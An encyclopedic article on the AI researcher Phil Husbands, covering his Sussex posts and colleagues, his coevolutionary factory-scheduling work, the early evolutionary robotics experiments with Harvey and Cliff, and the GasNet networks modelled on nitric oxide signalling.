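# Phil Husbands: career, evolutionary robotics and views on machine intelligence

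## Education, posts and colleagues

Phil Husbands is a British researcher in artificial intelligence (AI) who has spent most of his career at the University of Sussex, where he helped found evolutionary robotics in the early 1990s. Researchers in this field use artificial evolution to produce a robot's controller, meaning the program, neural network or circuit that turns its sensor readings into movements. They sometimes evolve the sensors or the body too. With the neuroscientist Michael O'Shea, Husbands also developed a type of neural network modelled on gas signalling in the brain, and he has written and edited books on the history and prospects of intelligent machines.

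Much of this work uses the genetic algorithm, a search method that produces new candidate solutions from the better existing ones. The programmer first chooses how to encode each candidate as a string of symbols or numbers, analogous to a genome. The computer generates a population of random strings, scores each one and picks parents with a bias towards high scores. It then splices pieces of two parents together (recombination), alters a few symbols at random (mutation) and repeats the cycle with the offspring, often for hundreds of generations. In one common scheme, a candidate with score f becomes a parent with probability f/F, where F is the sum of all the scores in the population. In a population of three candidates scoring 6, 3 and 1, the chances at each draw would be 60%, 30% and 10%. The weakest candidate keeps a small chance because it may carry part of a good solution that the others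 lack.

The fitness function is the rule that scores each candidate. It plays the role of survival and reproduction in nature, except that a person writes it. For a wheeled robot, it might be the distance covered in one minute, minus a penalty for each collision. The rule defines success but not how a robot achieves it, so its wording matters. Without the penalty, a robot that scrapes along obstacles would score as well as one that steers round them at the same speed.

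An artificial neural network is a set of simple units, loosely modelled on nerve cells, with connections of different strengths between them. Each unit multiplies every incoming signal by the strength, or weight, of its connection, adds up the results and passes the total through a fixed function to give its output. With inputs x₁ to xₙ and weights w₁ to wₙ, the output is g(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b), where b is a constant and g is the fixed function. In a robot, some units receive sensor readings and others drive the motors. Engineers usually set the weights by training the network on data. A genetic algorithm can also set them, because a list of weights and connections is a string that the algorithm can mutate and recombine.

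### From physics to AI

Husbands took a degree in physics at Manchester University in 1982, then worked in mathematical modelling and taught maths and physics. He recalled in *Memories of Maggie Boden* that the philosopher Margaret Boden's book *Artificial Intelligence and Natural Man* (1977) drew him into AI. He completed an MSc in information systems engineering at South Bank Polytechnic in 1985, then developed AI-based diagnostic systems for British Gas at its engineering research station.

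Edinburgh University recruited him from there as a research assistant on a project about AI in engineering. While in that job, from 1986 to 1989, he also wrote a PhD on planning and scheduling by coevolution, in which several populations evolve together and each individual's score depends on members of the other populations. He says hardly anyone in Britain knew about evolutionary search at the time. In 1988 Sussex interviewed him for a junior lectureship in AI at its School of Cognitive and Computing Sciences (COGS), with Boden, the dean, chairing the panel. Husbands started in 1989.

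A few weeks after Husbands started the job, Boden walked into his office and asked him to explain the difference between two types of evolutionary algorithm. He chalked diagrams and equations on the board. She accepted the diagrams but made him go through the equations again, one at a time, in plain English, and advised him to always do that if he wanted a wider audience. Husbands wrote that the lesson became more important as his research involved more disciplines.

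### COGS and the Evolutionary and Adaptive Systems group

Biologists and computer scientists had worked together at Sussex long before Husbands arrived. According to Husbands and O'Shea's *Coevolution of Biological and Computational Sciences at Sussex*, the university's earliest AI research and teaching took place in the School of Biological Sciences in the mid-1960s. The school's founding dean, the evolutionary theorist John Maynard Smith, had trained as an engineer and learned from the leading figures of cybernetics, the mid-twentieth-century study of control and communication in animals and machines. He encouraged the psychologist Stuart Sutherland, who wanted computational models of brain processes. In 1974 Boden, the vision researcher Max Clowes, the philosopher Aaron Sloman and the psychologist Alistair Chalmers started an interdisciplinary teaching programme, which grew into COGS.

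The philosopher Andy Clark recalled in the Cognitive Science Society's *Remembering Margaret A. Boden* that Boden turned the programme into a full school around 1987. Clark was hired in 1984 on the condition that he learn to program, because his colleagues used programming concepts as their common language. The University of Sussex's guide to research at COGS divided the school into four subject groups: computer science and AI, linguistics, philosophy, and psychology. Mike Sharples, who taught AI there, remembered philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists gathering in a "debugging room" to talk about artificial life, the study of lifelike processes in software, machines and other artificial systems.

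These are affectionate accounts by people who made their careers in the school, and they probably understate its failures, but they explain why Sussex suited Husbands. He specialised in a computing method borrowed from evolutionary theory, and at Sussex he had a dean who wanted to understand it and, elsewhere on campus, biologists who studied evolution and nervous systems.

Several others with biological interests joined COGS in the late 1980s and early 1990s, among them Clark, Harry Barrow, Dave Cliff, Inman Harvey and Michael Wheeler. With Husbands they formed the Evolutionary and Adaptive Systems group (EASy), and its members and the biologists began to attend each other's seminars. Sources disagree about when the group formed. Husbands and O'Shea put it in 1991, but Husbands's short biography on his own website gives 1992. The University of Sussex's *MSc in Evolutionary and Adaptive Systems*,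 an advertisement for students starting in October 2007, gives the group's age as "some 17 years", which points to about 1990. Wheeler's curriculum vitae, reproduced in the European Forum Alpbach's *Ph.D. Michael WHEELER*, dates the start of his Sussex doctorate to 1992. That fits the later date slightly better if he was a founding member, though he may have been at Sussex before then. All of these people were writing from memory years later, and an informal seminar group may well have existed before it had a name. The safest dating is 1991 or 1992. Husbands led the group until 2013.

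### The Centre for Computational Neuroscience and Robotics

Meanwhile, the biologists had won a large grant of their own. In the late 1980s the Science and Engineering Research Council, a government funding body, invited universities to compete for a long-term research centre in "simpler systems" neuroscience, the study of small nervous systems such as those of insects and molluscs. Paul Benjamin led the Sussex bid. O'Shea, who had just returned to Britain from the University of Geneva, agreed to direct the centre and bring his research team if the bid succeeded. An international panel visited the two finalists, Sussex and Cambridge, in the spring of 1990 and chose Sussex.

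O'Shea's neuroscientists and the members of EASy were convinced that studying simple systems was the best way to find the general mechanisms behind behaviour. An insect finds its way through a dangerous and changing world with a small brain, and a wiring diagram that works for an insect might also work for a mobile robot. The research also interested agrochemical firms, which wanted new targets for pesticides in the chemistry of insect brains, and information technology firms, which hoped for ideas they could use in AI.

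In 1995 the vice chancellor, Gordon Conway, offered money from the university's Research Development Fund for a new interdisciplinary centre and invited bids from the whole campus. O'Shea and Husbands coordinated the winning proposal. The Centre for Computational Neuroscience and Robotics (CCNR) opened in 1996 as a joint venture between O'Shea's research centre and COGS, and the award supported its first three years. The telecommunications company BT also gave significant support from the start. The research councils, especially the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), were starting to see the value of such work, and the university's early money put Sussex in a good position to apply for their funding. The CCNR later attracted several million pounds. It had its own laboratories and offices, where biologists and AI researchers worked side by side.

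The founders wanted to give biologists computational models for testing their theories of nervous systems, and engineers new designs for robot control. The University of Sussex's *The smartest machines can learn from nature* describes how the centre's researchers studied insect navigation by combining behavioural experiments with computer and robot models. They wanted to find out how such small brains learn about their surroundings so quickly. They also recorded signals from networks of cultured nerve cells. The European Space Agency funded some of the work with planetary exploration in mind. The researchers also hoped to see robots used in factories, forestry and agriculture, but the account describes no working product. Adrian Thompson, another member of the centre, applied biologically inspired techniques to electronics design. From 2000 the centre also ran a residency programme for artists,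 including Stelarc and Paul Brown.

Three of the centre's earliest PhD graduates became established academics at Sussex. Anil Seth returned after several years in the United States and became a co-director of the university's centre for consciousness science. Andy Philippides studied mathematics at Cambridge and came to COGS in 1995 for a master's degree. He then completed a doctorate at the CCNR and became a professor in 2017, according to his university profile, *Andy Philippides*. Paul Graham is now professor of neuroethology, the study of the neural basis of animals' natural behaviour.

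O'Shea and Husbands directed the CCNR together until 2012. The current co-directors are Philippides, Graham and Thomas Nowotny, a specialist in computational neuroscience, according to the University of Sussex's *Centre for Computational Neuroscience and Robotics*. Two of the three trained at the centre. Robohub's *Robot Talk Episode 154* (2026) lists Philippides as a co-director as of May 2026.

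### Teaching and later posts

Husbands co-founded the EASy master's degree in 1996, the year the CCNR opened. Students spent two terms on coursework and then completed a large supervised project. Applicants needed enough programming experience to begin programming for projects in the first term, and enough mathematical or scientific training to think analytically about complex systems. In its advertisement for 2007 entry, the University of Sussex said that over 100 former students had finished doctorates or were working on them, at universities around the world. This figure comes from recruitment material, which also claimed that EASy was probably the world's largest group of its kind, but even a somewhat lower number would be substantial for a specialised course about ten years old. Husbands taught evolutionary computation and neural networks for robots alongside Harvey, Seth, Philippides,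 Thompson and others. Current listings no longer use the degree's name, though the careers service Prospects includes a Sussex master's course whose description still mentions the EASy research group.

He was director of graduate studies from 1999 to 2009, first in COGS and then in the Department of Informatics that replaced it, and director of research in Informatics from 2009 to 2011. Husbands reports in *Research* that he has supervised or co-supervised more than 40 PhD students to completion. His projects had public funding from Britain and Europe, and their partners included Intel, Rolls-Royce and the Post Office.

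Sussex made Husbands professor of computer science and AI in 2001 and research professor of AI in 2014. He has since retired, and was emeritus professor by June 2026, when he wrote the university's *Obituary* (2026) for Inman Harvey. His university profile, *Phil Husbands*, and the University of Sussex's 2026 staff list also give his title as emeritus. Other pages on the university's website still use older titles. The CCNR's list of people has him as "Research Professor", and the university's *School of Engineering and Informatics* has him as "Professor of Artificial Intelligence". Some online biographies describe him as the current head of EASy and co-director of the CCNR. His own dates are more reliable: he led EASy until 2013 and co-directed the CCNR until 2012, which agrees with the CCNR's current list of directors. He has continued his research in retirement, and his *Selected Publications*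 includes a 2026 article with F. Rodriguez-Vergara on whether every cognitive phenomenon is computable.

### Colleagues

Husbands's closest long-term collaborator was O'Shea, who contributed the neuroscience. Other colleagues brought expertise in philosophy, the history of robots, insect vision and evolutionary theory.

The philosopher Michael Wheeler took his doctorate at Sussex and later taught at Stirling, where he is now emeritus professor. He asked whether explanations of intelligent action must refer to inner representations, states inside an animal or robot that stand for things in the world. Evolved robots make the question hard to avoid because nobody designed their controllers to contain such states. In *Friends Reunited?*, Wheeler (2005) examined two challenges that evolutionary robotics poses to representational explanations. The first is that factors outside the nervous system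 sometimes account for the rich and flexible behaviour that theorists would normally credit to representations. Wheeler argued that believers in representation can resist this challenge. He took the second more seriously. When the parts of a system influence one another continuously, and each part's contribution shifts with context and over time, it is difficult to pick out one part and say what it represents.

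Owen Holland came to Sussex later, after posts at institutions including the University of the West of England, Caltech and Essex, and is now emeritus professor of cognitive robotics. He had worked on groups of cooperating robots and on algorithms modelled on ants. He also recovered and restored one of the robot "tortoises" that the neurophysiologist Grey Walter built around 1950. In 2004 he won funding to study whether a humanlike robot with a model of itself and of the world might show features of consciousness. Husbands, Holland and Wheeler edited *The Mechanical Mind in History* (2008).

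Dave Cliff was one of Husbands's two main partners in the early robot experiments. He had modelled how hoverflies process what they see in flight, which was useful preparation for building robots that steer by vision. On his Bristol profile, *Professor Dave Cliff*, he also mentions research on evolutionary "arms races" between predators and prey. These are a form of coevolution, so the research was close to the subject of Husbands's PhD. Cliff left Sussex for the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and moved into industry in 1998, according to the University of Southampton (2005). By then he had designed an automated trading program that learns from experience, and in 2001 a team at IBM showed that it could beat human traders. He has been at Bristol since 2007.

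The other partner was Inman Harvey, who studied mathematics and philosophy at Cambridge, ran an import-export business for twenty years, trading mainly with Afghanistan, and enrolled at COGS as a mature student in 1988. Husbands tells the story in his University of Sussex obituary of Harvey. At school in Bristol, Harvey was a close friend of Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks. Hinton told Husbands that Harvey had suggested to him when they were teenagers that a memory might be spread over many brain cells, with each cell helping to store many memories, and that this idea drove Hinton's research for the next 60 years. From 1986 the two men argued about how machines should learn. Harvey favoured reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from reward, over backpropagation, in which it adjusts its weights by tracing errors back through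 the network.

Harvey's doctoral thesis supplied the theory of artificial evolution behind the robot experiments that he, Husbands and Cliff carried out in the 1990s. Harvey was a founding member of the CCNR, joined the COGS faculty in 1999 and directed the EASy master's degree from 2000 until he retired in 2011. Others shared the high opinion of him in the obituary by a friend of more than thirty years, who was bound to be generous. The International Society for Artificial Life gave him a lifetime achievement award in 2015. He died suddenly on 5 June 2026, and Nehaniv, Lewis and colleagues (2026) dedicated *ALIFE 2026*, the proceedings of that summer's artificial life conference, to his memory. In September the International Society for Artificial Life (2026) announced that the journal *Artificial Life* had published a full obituary by Husbands and Ezequiel Di Paolo, who had taught with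 Harvey on the master's degree.

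## Artificial evolution, from factory schedules to robot controllers

Husbands came to artificial evolution through factory planning. A workshop that machines metal parts needs a process plan for each part, which lists the operations, their order, and the machine and tool for each operation. It also needs a schedule that fits all the plans together. Companies usually finish the plans first and hand them to a scheduler. In his Edinburgh thesis, *An Integrated Approach to Process Planning and Scheduling Using Genetic Algorithms*, Husbands objected that planning and scheduling are one problem. The cheapest plans for several parts may all use the same machine, so the parts queue for it while other machines stand idle.

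His system first found the valid ways of making each part. It worked backwards from the finished shape, choosing a process that could have cut each hole or slot and then "filling" it, until only the raw block remained. Husbands tried to find a cheap plan using A* search and branch and bound, two established methods that build a solution step by step, but there were too many combinations for either to work. Frank Mill, who supervised the project, suggested genetic algorithms, which work on complete plans instead. Mill also had the idea of separating the generation of possible plans from the search for good ones.

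### Plans that compete for machines

*Simulated Co-Evolution as The Mechanism for Emergent Planning and Scheduling* (Husbands and Mill, 1991) presented a version for several parts at once. Each part has its own population of plans, and a plan can breed only with others for the same part. A plan's cost combines its machining cost, which depends on that plan alone, with time spent waiting. To measure the waiting, the computer takes one plan for each part and simulates the workshop carrying them all out together. A plan does well if it has a low machining cost and rarely conflicts with the others. The simulation also shows which machine does what and when, so nobody has to write a separate schedule.

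When two plans need a machine at the same time, a member of another evolving population decides between them. In *Experiments with an ecosystems model for integrated production planning*, Husbands, McIlhagga and Ives call these members Arbitrators. Each is a string of bits, one for every pair of parts at each stage of production, and each bit determines which part of the pair has priority. With N parts and S stages, an Arbitrator needs S × N(N − 1)/2 bits, so ten parts and five stages need 225. Arbitrators that settle conflicts at lower cost have more offspring.

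An invented example shows the effect. Parts A and B both arrive at hour 0 and need the same milling machine. A takes two hours and is due at hour 5, while B takes three hours and is due at hour 3. Each schedule's score is the average time the parts spend in the workshop plus twice their total lateness, a formula that gave Husbands and colleagues particularly good results. Lower scores are better. If the Arbitrator puts A first, A finishes at hour 2 and B at hour 5, two hours late, so the score is 3.5 + 4 = 7.5. If B goes first, B finishes at hour 3 and A at hour 5, both on time, and the score falls to 4. If a mutation moves A to an older machine that takes four hours, the parts no longer conflict. A finishes at hour 4 and B at hour 3, for a score of 3.5. A's new plan takes twice as long as its old one, but it is better as long as B needs the milling machine.

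The 1991 version consisted of ordinary sequential genetic algorithms that interacted with one another. The thesis has a section titled "Early MIMD Implementation", and MIMD is a class of parallel computer, so separate processors probably ran at least some of the algorithms. Husbands found this version unsatisfactory. He spread the populations of the later version, the subject of a 1994 paper on distributed coevolution, over a grid whose opposite edges joined. Each cell held one plan for each part and one Arbitrator. Plans competed for machines with the others in their own cell and bred only with plans for the same part a few cells away. This version gave better results from fewer evaluations. "Distributed" describes the layout of the populations, since one computer can work through the cells in turn or several can share them.

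Husbands and colleagues tested the grid version on 100 problems based on data from David Brown Vehicle Transmissions, with up to 14 jobs and 25 machines. They compared it with simulated annealing, a random search that sometimes accepts a worse solution to avoid getting stuck, and with dispatching rules, which pick the next job by simple local criteria. All three methods used a comparable number of evaluations.

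| Average over 100 problems | Coevolution | Simulated annealing | Dispatching rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to finish all jobs | 81.22 | 89.09 | 95.96 |
| Proportion of jobs late | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.31 |
| Total lateness | 5.84 | 8.87 | 30.28 |
| Total machining time | 171.75 | 191.22 | 218.13 |
| Mean time per job in the workshop | 34.86 | 36.10 | 41.37 |

Coevolution improved on annealing by an average of 16.58% across the five measures. Most of that gain came from fewer and shorter delays, and the mean time per job improved by only about 3%. The figures for the other two methods came from an earlier thesis by another researcher, so better-tuned versions might have narrowed the gap. Unlike the other methods, coevolution typically gave eight or nine different solutions of very high quality in a single run.

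### The case for evolving controllers

At Sussex, Husbands applied artificial evolution to robots, an approach he and Harvey argued for in *Evolution versus design* (1992). Harvey, Husbands and Cliff also argued in *Issues in Evolutionary Robotics* (1993) that designing controllers by hand becomes prohibitively difficult as they grow more complex. Cliff, Harvey and Husbands stated the case most fully in *Explorations in Evolutionary Robotics* (1993).

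They began by arguing that a robot that can only feel its surroundings has to stay close to walls and other fixed objects. A more capable robot needs to sense things at a distance, and they saw vision as an attractive way to do it. Their argument is reasonable for a robot that must cross open space, although they accepted that wall-following is good enough for some jobs. Vision also makes the controller harder to design.

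Rodney Brooks at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had built successful robots in layers. He wired in a simple behaviour from sensors to motors, debugged it and then added a more complex one on top. The central premise of Cliff and colleagues' reply was that each new layer can affect every existing one, either directly or by changing what the robot encounters. A designer cannot foresee all these interactions. Five layers have 10 possible pairs, ten have 45 and twenty have 190, before counting effects that involve three or more layers.

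The arithmetic correctly counts the possible interactions, but engineers keep large systems manageable by restricting which parts can affect each other, so most of the 45 pairs may be harmless. The premise is best read as a forecast, because Cliff and colleagues had no measurements of how design effort grows. They wrote that manual design "may" become too difficult and declined to rule it out.

They argued that evolution avoids the difficulty because it needs only a score for behaviour, so nobody has to divide the controller into modules. That is true of the algorithm, but someone still has to choose a fitness function and test conditions that reward the desired behaviour. Interactions also make evolution harder. If every connection affects the others, one mutation can ruin a good controller, and combining two good controllers that work differently will usually produce a bad one. Harvey's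 answer was to keep the population genetically similar, let the genomes grow slowly and move from easy tasks to harder ones.

For the same reason, the Sussex group preferred to evolve neural networks. Brooks had proposed evolving programs in a high-level language, where a small edit can change behaviour drastically. Cliff and colleagues wanted lower-level building blocks, so that evolution could take smaller steps and the programmer's assumptions would not restrict the search. They allowed connections to form loops and signals to take time, because a controller must coordinate movements over time as well as react to its latest sensor reading.

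Finally, they pointed to nature as proof that evolution can produce such controllers "given appropriate resources". Animals do prove this, but natural evolution had billions of years and enormous populations. Experiments would have to show whether a few dozen candidates and a hundred generations were enough.

### A simulated robot with two eyes

Cliff and colleagues simulated a round, two-wheeled robot, modelled on a real one in the Sussex engineering department. It had six touch sensors and two light sensors. It started near the edge of a circular room with a black wall and a white floor and ceiling, and its task was to reach the centre quickly and stay there. The fitness function added up the robot's closeness to the centre over 100 time steps and had no term for vision.

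The network had eight inputs, one for each sensor, and four outputs, two for each wheel. Each unit added up its inputs and a little random noise. Its output was 0 if the sum was below 0, half the sum between 0 and 2, and 1 above that. A strongly active unit could also veto another unit, silencing its ordinary output. All connections had equal strength. Evolution determined which connections existed, the number of additional units between inputs and outputs, the eyes' field of view, and the angle between the directions they pointed. The eye settings alone had 256 possible combinations.

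The researchers ran eight populations of 60 controllers for 100 generations each. The computer tested every controller eight times from different starting positions and kept only its lowest score, which favoured reliable controllers over lucky ones. Typically, three to five of the eight populations improved only moderately on their initial random controllers, and the rest came close to the maximum score. The best robot drove to the centre and then spun on the spot.

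To find out how it did this, the researchers drew the network as a circuit diagram, removed the connections that had no effect and recorded each unit's activity as the robot moved. The controller steered by vision alone. Once it could avoid the wall by sight, it no longer needed the touch sensors, and a unit that had originally received a touch signal now helped to process visual signals. Another controller from this research worked in circular rooms of many sizes, although it had evolved in only one. The results were encouraging, but the environment was very easy. The group said they aimed to show that the method was plausible, "not that we could make a simulated robot wander around an empty cylindrical room".

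### The gantry robot

Harvey, Husbands and Cliff next replaced the simulated eyes with a camera (*Seeing the Light*, 1994). The robot was a cylinder 15 centimetres wide, hung from a motorised frame, or gantry, that moved it as if it had two wheels. The camera pointed down at an angled mirror, which turned to face the direction of travel. A computer outside the robot ran the neural network, while another program tracked the robot's position, scored it and returned it to the start. The apparatus could test controllers unattended for long periods.

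The network received only the average brightness of three circular patches in the camera's view, on a scale from 0 to 15. Each genome specified the size and position of the patches, which evolved together with the network's connections. The population was 30, and a generation took about an hour and a half.

The first task was to approach a strip of white paper 150 centimetres wide. Two runs from random populations made little progress in 15 generations. The researchers then watched a random population, chose one robot whose movement changed when the paper came into view, and filled the next population with copies of it. Two runs from this start produced very good controllers in under ten generations. The researchers reported this step openly and considered it part of human-directed evolution. The score alone had not been enough, because noise dominated the scores at that stage and the official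 fitness function could not reliably pick out a promising robot.

Next they replaced the strip with a target 22 centimetres wide. Within six generations they had a controller that could find it from new starting points, as well as smaller targets and targets of other shapes. It also followed a white cylinder as someone pushed it around the floor. A separate run that skipped the earlier wide target took 15 generations and produced controllers that were much worse at these variations. Harvey and colleagues warned that such a small comparison had no statistical weight.

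In the hardest test, the robot had to approach a white triangle and ignore a white rectangle of the same height and base width. The robot scored more as it neared the triangle, with triple credit close to it, and lost points if it came close to the rectangle. Evolution started from the population that had mastered the small target, and after about 15 more generations the best robots reached the triangle from all four starting positions. Husbands later used a similar test for GasNets, his networks modelled on gas signalling.

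Analysis showed that the controller used only two patches. The robot turned on the spot when both were dark, drove straight ahead when only the second was bright, and turned when both were bright. If it detected the edge of the rectangle, it began to approach, but both patches brightened as the shape grew larger in view, and the robot turned towards the triangle. On the way to the triangle, the first patch sometimes brightened too, but a slight turn darkened it again and the robot continued. The rule worked because of where the patches lay relative to the triangle's outline. The reported tests all used the same two shapes, so the controller might well have failed with a different triangle.

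It would be hard to find a description of a triangle in such a network. In *Knowledge-based vision and simple visual machines*, Cliff and Noble (1997) made the general point that internal representations are difficult to identify in evolved vision systems. Wheeler later examined this problem, of which these controllers are concrete cases.

In the small-target controller, a software error had switched off the touch sensors and left one of their input units producing random noise. The controller had evolved to use that noise in the feedback loops that made the robot turn and search. Other controllers depended on accidental features of the room, and when the researchers changed the task, the robots chased spots of reflected light on the walls.

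### Sharing the credit

Harvey and colleagues believed that they were the first to evolve visually guided behaviour in the real world, but others had already evolved a controller for a real robot. In 1992, M. Anthony Lewis, Andrew Fagg and Alan Solidum, in California, evolved walking in a six-legged robot, with human observers scoring each attempt. Cliff and colleagues acknowledged this work and cited researchers who had speculated in 1987 and 1988 about evolving robot programs.

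The Wikipedia article *Evolutionary robotics* traces the field's foundations to Italy's national research council in Rome, where Stefano Nolfi worked. It credits three groups with promising results in 1992 and 1993: the Sussex trio, the Californians, and Dario Floreano and Francesco Mondada in Lausanne. The Lausanne researchers used the Khepera, a wheeled robot six centimetres across that could run on a desk while connected to a computer. In *Evolutionary Robotics*, Floreano credited Cliff, Harvey and Husbands with introducing the field's name.

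Husbands is therefore one of several founders. His distinctive contribution before the robot research was the coevolution of plans. The robot experiments were joint work that drew on Harvey's evolutionary theory and on a vision simulator that Cliff originally wrote for a flying insect. Four engineers, Tony Simpson, Martin Nock, Jerry Mitchell and Harry Butterworth, designed and built the gantry. Husbands later wrote the chapter on evolutionary robotics for the *Springer Handbook of Robotics* with two other founders, Floreano and Nolfi, in 2008, and a new version with them and Josh Bongard in 2016.

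### Time, transfer and scale

One possible criticism of the method is the time it takes. One run of the 1993 experiment involved 60 controllers, eight trials each and 100 generations, or 48,000 trials. At 25 seconds per trial, the length of a gantry trial, a real robot would need about two weeks of continuous movement. The simulation took a day on a workstation. On the gantry, the researchers used fewer controllers, fewer trials and far fewer generations. They argued that the comparison would shift in favour of hardware as scenes became more detailed, because a detailed view takes longer to simulate but no longer to capture with a camera.

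Simulation brings a different problem, called the reality gap, in which a controller that evolved in simulation may perform worse on a real robot. Controllers can evolve to depend on any regularity that raises their score, including errors in the simulator. Cliff and colleagues recommended basing simulations on measurements from a real robot, adding noise throughout and regularly testing evolved controllers on the real machine. Nick Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey took up the question in *Noise and the reality gap* (1995), one of the older papers that Husbands says readers still regularly request. They evolved controllers in simulation that worked on a real robot, but the simulated noise had to match the robot's. With too little noise, a controller could come to rely on readings more exact than any real sensor gives. The faulty touch unit on the gantry suggests that a controller can also come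 to rely on noise, so one evolved with too much could fail on a quieter robot.

This showed that transfer was possible for a simple robot. In 1996 Maja Matarić and Cliff objected that more complicated robots would need more complicated simulations, until simulation was no longer faster than using the real robot. Researchers still evolve most controllers in simulation, but the objection still applies to robots that use vision, because a realistic visual world is slow to build and takes a lot of computation to run.

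Evolving controllers on real equipment did not fully solve the problem. Those evolved on the gantry by day worked poorly under artificial light at night, and vice versa, so the researchers had to screen out most of the daylight. The gantry's software also only roughly imitated the momentum of a wheeled robot, and the group never tried its controllers on one.

Harder tasks are the most serious difficulty. If no controller in a random population does anything useful, the scores provide no basis for selection, as happened with the wide target. The Sussex group responded by starting with an easy task and building on each success. The gantry results are consistent with this approach but come from very few runs, and the approach requires someone to devise a suitable series of tasks. Husbands and his colleagues moved on to more demanding problems, including two-legged walking in a physics simulation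 (2002) and cooperation within a team of real robots (2003). Both were still specific tasks chosen by the researchers, far from the general competence envisaged in the original argument.

### Evolved circuits and the position today

Another way to avoid simulating a controller is to evolve the physical circuit. *Evolutionary Robotics*, a 1997 overview of the Sussex research by Harvey, Husbands and colleagues, includes a real robot whose controller had evolved directly in hardware. Thompson, the group's electronics specialist, co-wrote it and returned to the subject in 2020 with Husbands, Michael Garvie and others in *Evolved Transistor Array Robot Controllers*. The genome configures electronic components, and the score depends on what the resulting circuit does. Evolution can then use electrical effects that a designer would normally suppress, but the circuit may depend on peculiarities of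 the chip on which it evolved.

The Sussex argument that people should specify the behaviour and let a machine find the controller has lasted better than the choice of evolution as the search method. Evolution is no longer the obvious alternative to designing a controller by hand. Gradient descent now trains nearly all large neural networks. It calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error, so a single example can guide the adjustment of millions of weights at once. A genetic algorithm gets only one number from each trial, the score, and has to find helpful changes by testing mutations. Reinforcement learning also starts from scores, in the form of rewards, but its most widely used methods for neural networks convert them into gradients.

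Evolution still has an advantage where there is no gradient to follow, as in choosing the order of operations in a factory, whether a connection is present, or how a circuit is wired. Husbands's recent research has largely moved to other topics. The titles from 2025 and 2026 in his list of selected publications concern touch sensors, agency and the limits of computation, and none is about an evolved robot controller. In 2024, however, he and F. Varna published two new search algorithms based on animal behaviour, which, like genetic algorithms, work with a population of candidate solutions.

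## Robot controllers modelled on nervous systems

In a 2002 talk, *From Neuroscience to Robotics*, Husbands asked whether engineers could apply useful principles from brain science to robot controllers. The Sussex group had already tried this with a form of chemical signalling. The units in the early Sussex controllers affected one another only along their connections, but nerve cells can also influence cells they are not connected to.

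### Nitric oxide in the brain

A conventional neurotransmitter carries a signal across a synapse, the junction between two nerve cells. Most neurotransmitter molecules cannot pass through cell membranes, and the brain quickly breaks them down or reabsorbs them, so the signal stays close to where it started. Nitric oxide (NO) is a gas whose small molecules pass through membranes and spread in all directions. A cell cannot store NO, so it makes the gas when its internal calcium rises, and the gas escapes from the cell's whole surface. NO sets off chemical changes in the cells it reaches, altering how those cells respond to other signals. Biologists call this modulation, as distinct from exciting or inhibiting a cell.

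The spread of NO is difficult to measure, so the Sussex group modelled it with the equation ∂C/∂t = D∇²C − λC, where C is the concentration, D measures how fast the gas diffuses and λ is the rate at which chemical reactions destroy it. The first term on the right represents diffusion from high concentrations to low ones, and the second represents the loss of a fixed proportion of the gas per unit of time. The group used a D of 3,300 square micrometres per second and a half-life of five seconds. With these values, a molecule that survives for five seconds typically ends up about 0.3 millimetres from where it began.

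Earlier models treated the source of nitric oxide (NO) as a point. This made the concentration at the source infinite and gave the same result for a thin fibre and a large cell that produced the same amount of gas. In *Four-Dimensional Neuronal Signaling by Nitric Oxide* (2000), Philippides, Husbands and O'Shea calculated how NO spreads from sources with realistic shapes. They found that it collects in places where no cell produces it, and that these reservoirs affect where and when the signal arrives.

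Philippides, Husbands and colleagues (2003), in *Structure based models of NO diffusion in the nervous system*, gave the example of a large mollusc nerve cell, 200 micrometres across, that makes nitric oxide (NO) everywhere except in its nucleus. After a burst of production lasting a tenth of a second, NO continues to build up in the nucleus and then spreads outwards. A cell 225 micrometres from the centre that responds to a concentration of 0.1 micromolar would start reacting 0.6 seconds after production stopped and continue for about four seconds.

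In the model, the gas from a single fibre three micrometres thick or less never reached the concentration needed to affect its neighbours, however long the fibre produced it, but many such fibres together could reach that threshold. With 100 fibres, each two micrometres thick and 36 micrometres apart, almost nothing happened for the first 0.6 seconds. A tenth of a second later, the gas was above the threshold across more than 50,000 square micrometres. A mesh of fine fibres would therefore respond to sustained activity but not to short bursts, which would make sense if the signal controls blood flow to busy parts of the brain.

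The exact figures are uncertain because the group estimated the production rate from measurements of rabbit blood vessel cells. A different rate would change the thickness at which a fibre becomes too weak to act alone, but small sources would still need to act together if they were weak enough. *Production and diffusion model of Nitric Oxide for bioinspired spiking neural networks* (Trapani, Antonietti and colleagues, 2023) found the same general pattern in a separate model. A single active source had only a local effect, while several close together affected a wider volume.

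### How a GasNet works

In 1998, Husbands turned the idea into a robot controller called the GasNet, an artificial neural network in which some nodes release a simulated gas that changes how nearby nodes respond. *Better Living Through Chemistry* (Husbands, Smith and colleagues, 1998) gives the standard definition and describes the network as a loose abstraction of the biology.

The nodes lie on a flat plane. Each link between them has a weight of +1 (excitatory) or −1 (inhibitory). At time step n, the output of node i is

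Oᵢ(n) = tanh[kᵢ(n) × (Σⱼ wⱼᵢOⱼ(n − 1) + Iᵢ(n)) + bᵢ]

The sum adds up the previous outputs of all the nodes linked to node i, each multiplied by its weight w. I is any sensor input, b is a constant, and tanh is an S-shaped function that keeps the output between −1 and 1. k sets how strongly the node responds to its input. In an ordinary network k stays fixed, but in a GasNet the gas changes it.

A node can release one of two gases. Depending on its genome, it does so when its own output exceeds 0.5 or when the concentration of a particular gas around it exceeds 0.1. At distance d from the node, the concentration is

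C(d, t) = C₀ × e^(−2d/r) × T(t) if d is less than r, and 0 otherwise

Here r is the furthest the gas can reach, and C₀ is a constant, set to 1. T rises linearly from 0 to 1 over s time steps while the node is emitting, and falls at the same rate once emission stops. Evolution sets r and s separately for each node. The concentrations from different nodes add up.

Husbands and colleagues called this curve a Gaussian, although their formula is an ordinary exponential. Smith, Husbands and colleagues (2002), in *Neuronal Plasticity and Temporal Adaptivity*, used a true Gaussian, e^(−(d/r)²). The difference matters most near the edge of the gas cloud, where the concentration is about 14% of its central value with the exponential and 37% with the Gaussian.

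The gas changes k by moving the node along a list of eleven values: −4, −2, −1, −0.5, −0.25, 0, 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2 and 4. If the node's default position on the list is p, and C₁ and C₂ are the concentrations of the two gases at the node, its new position is

p + C₁(11 − p) − C₂p

rounded down and kept within the list. Gas 1 therefore raises k and gas 2 lowers it.

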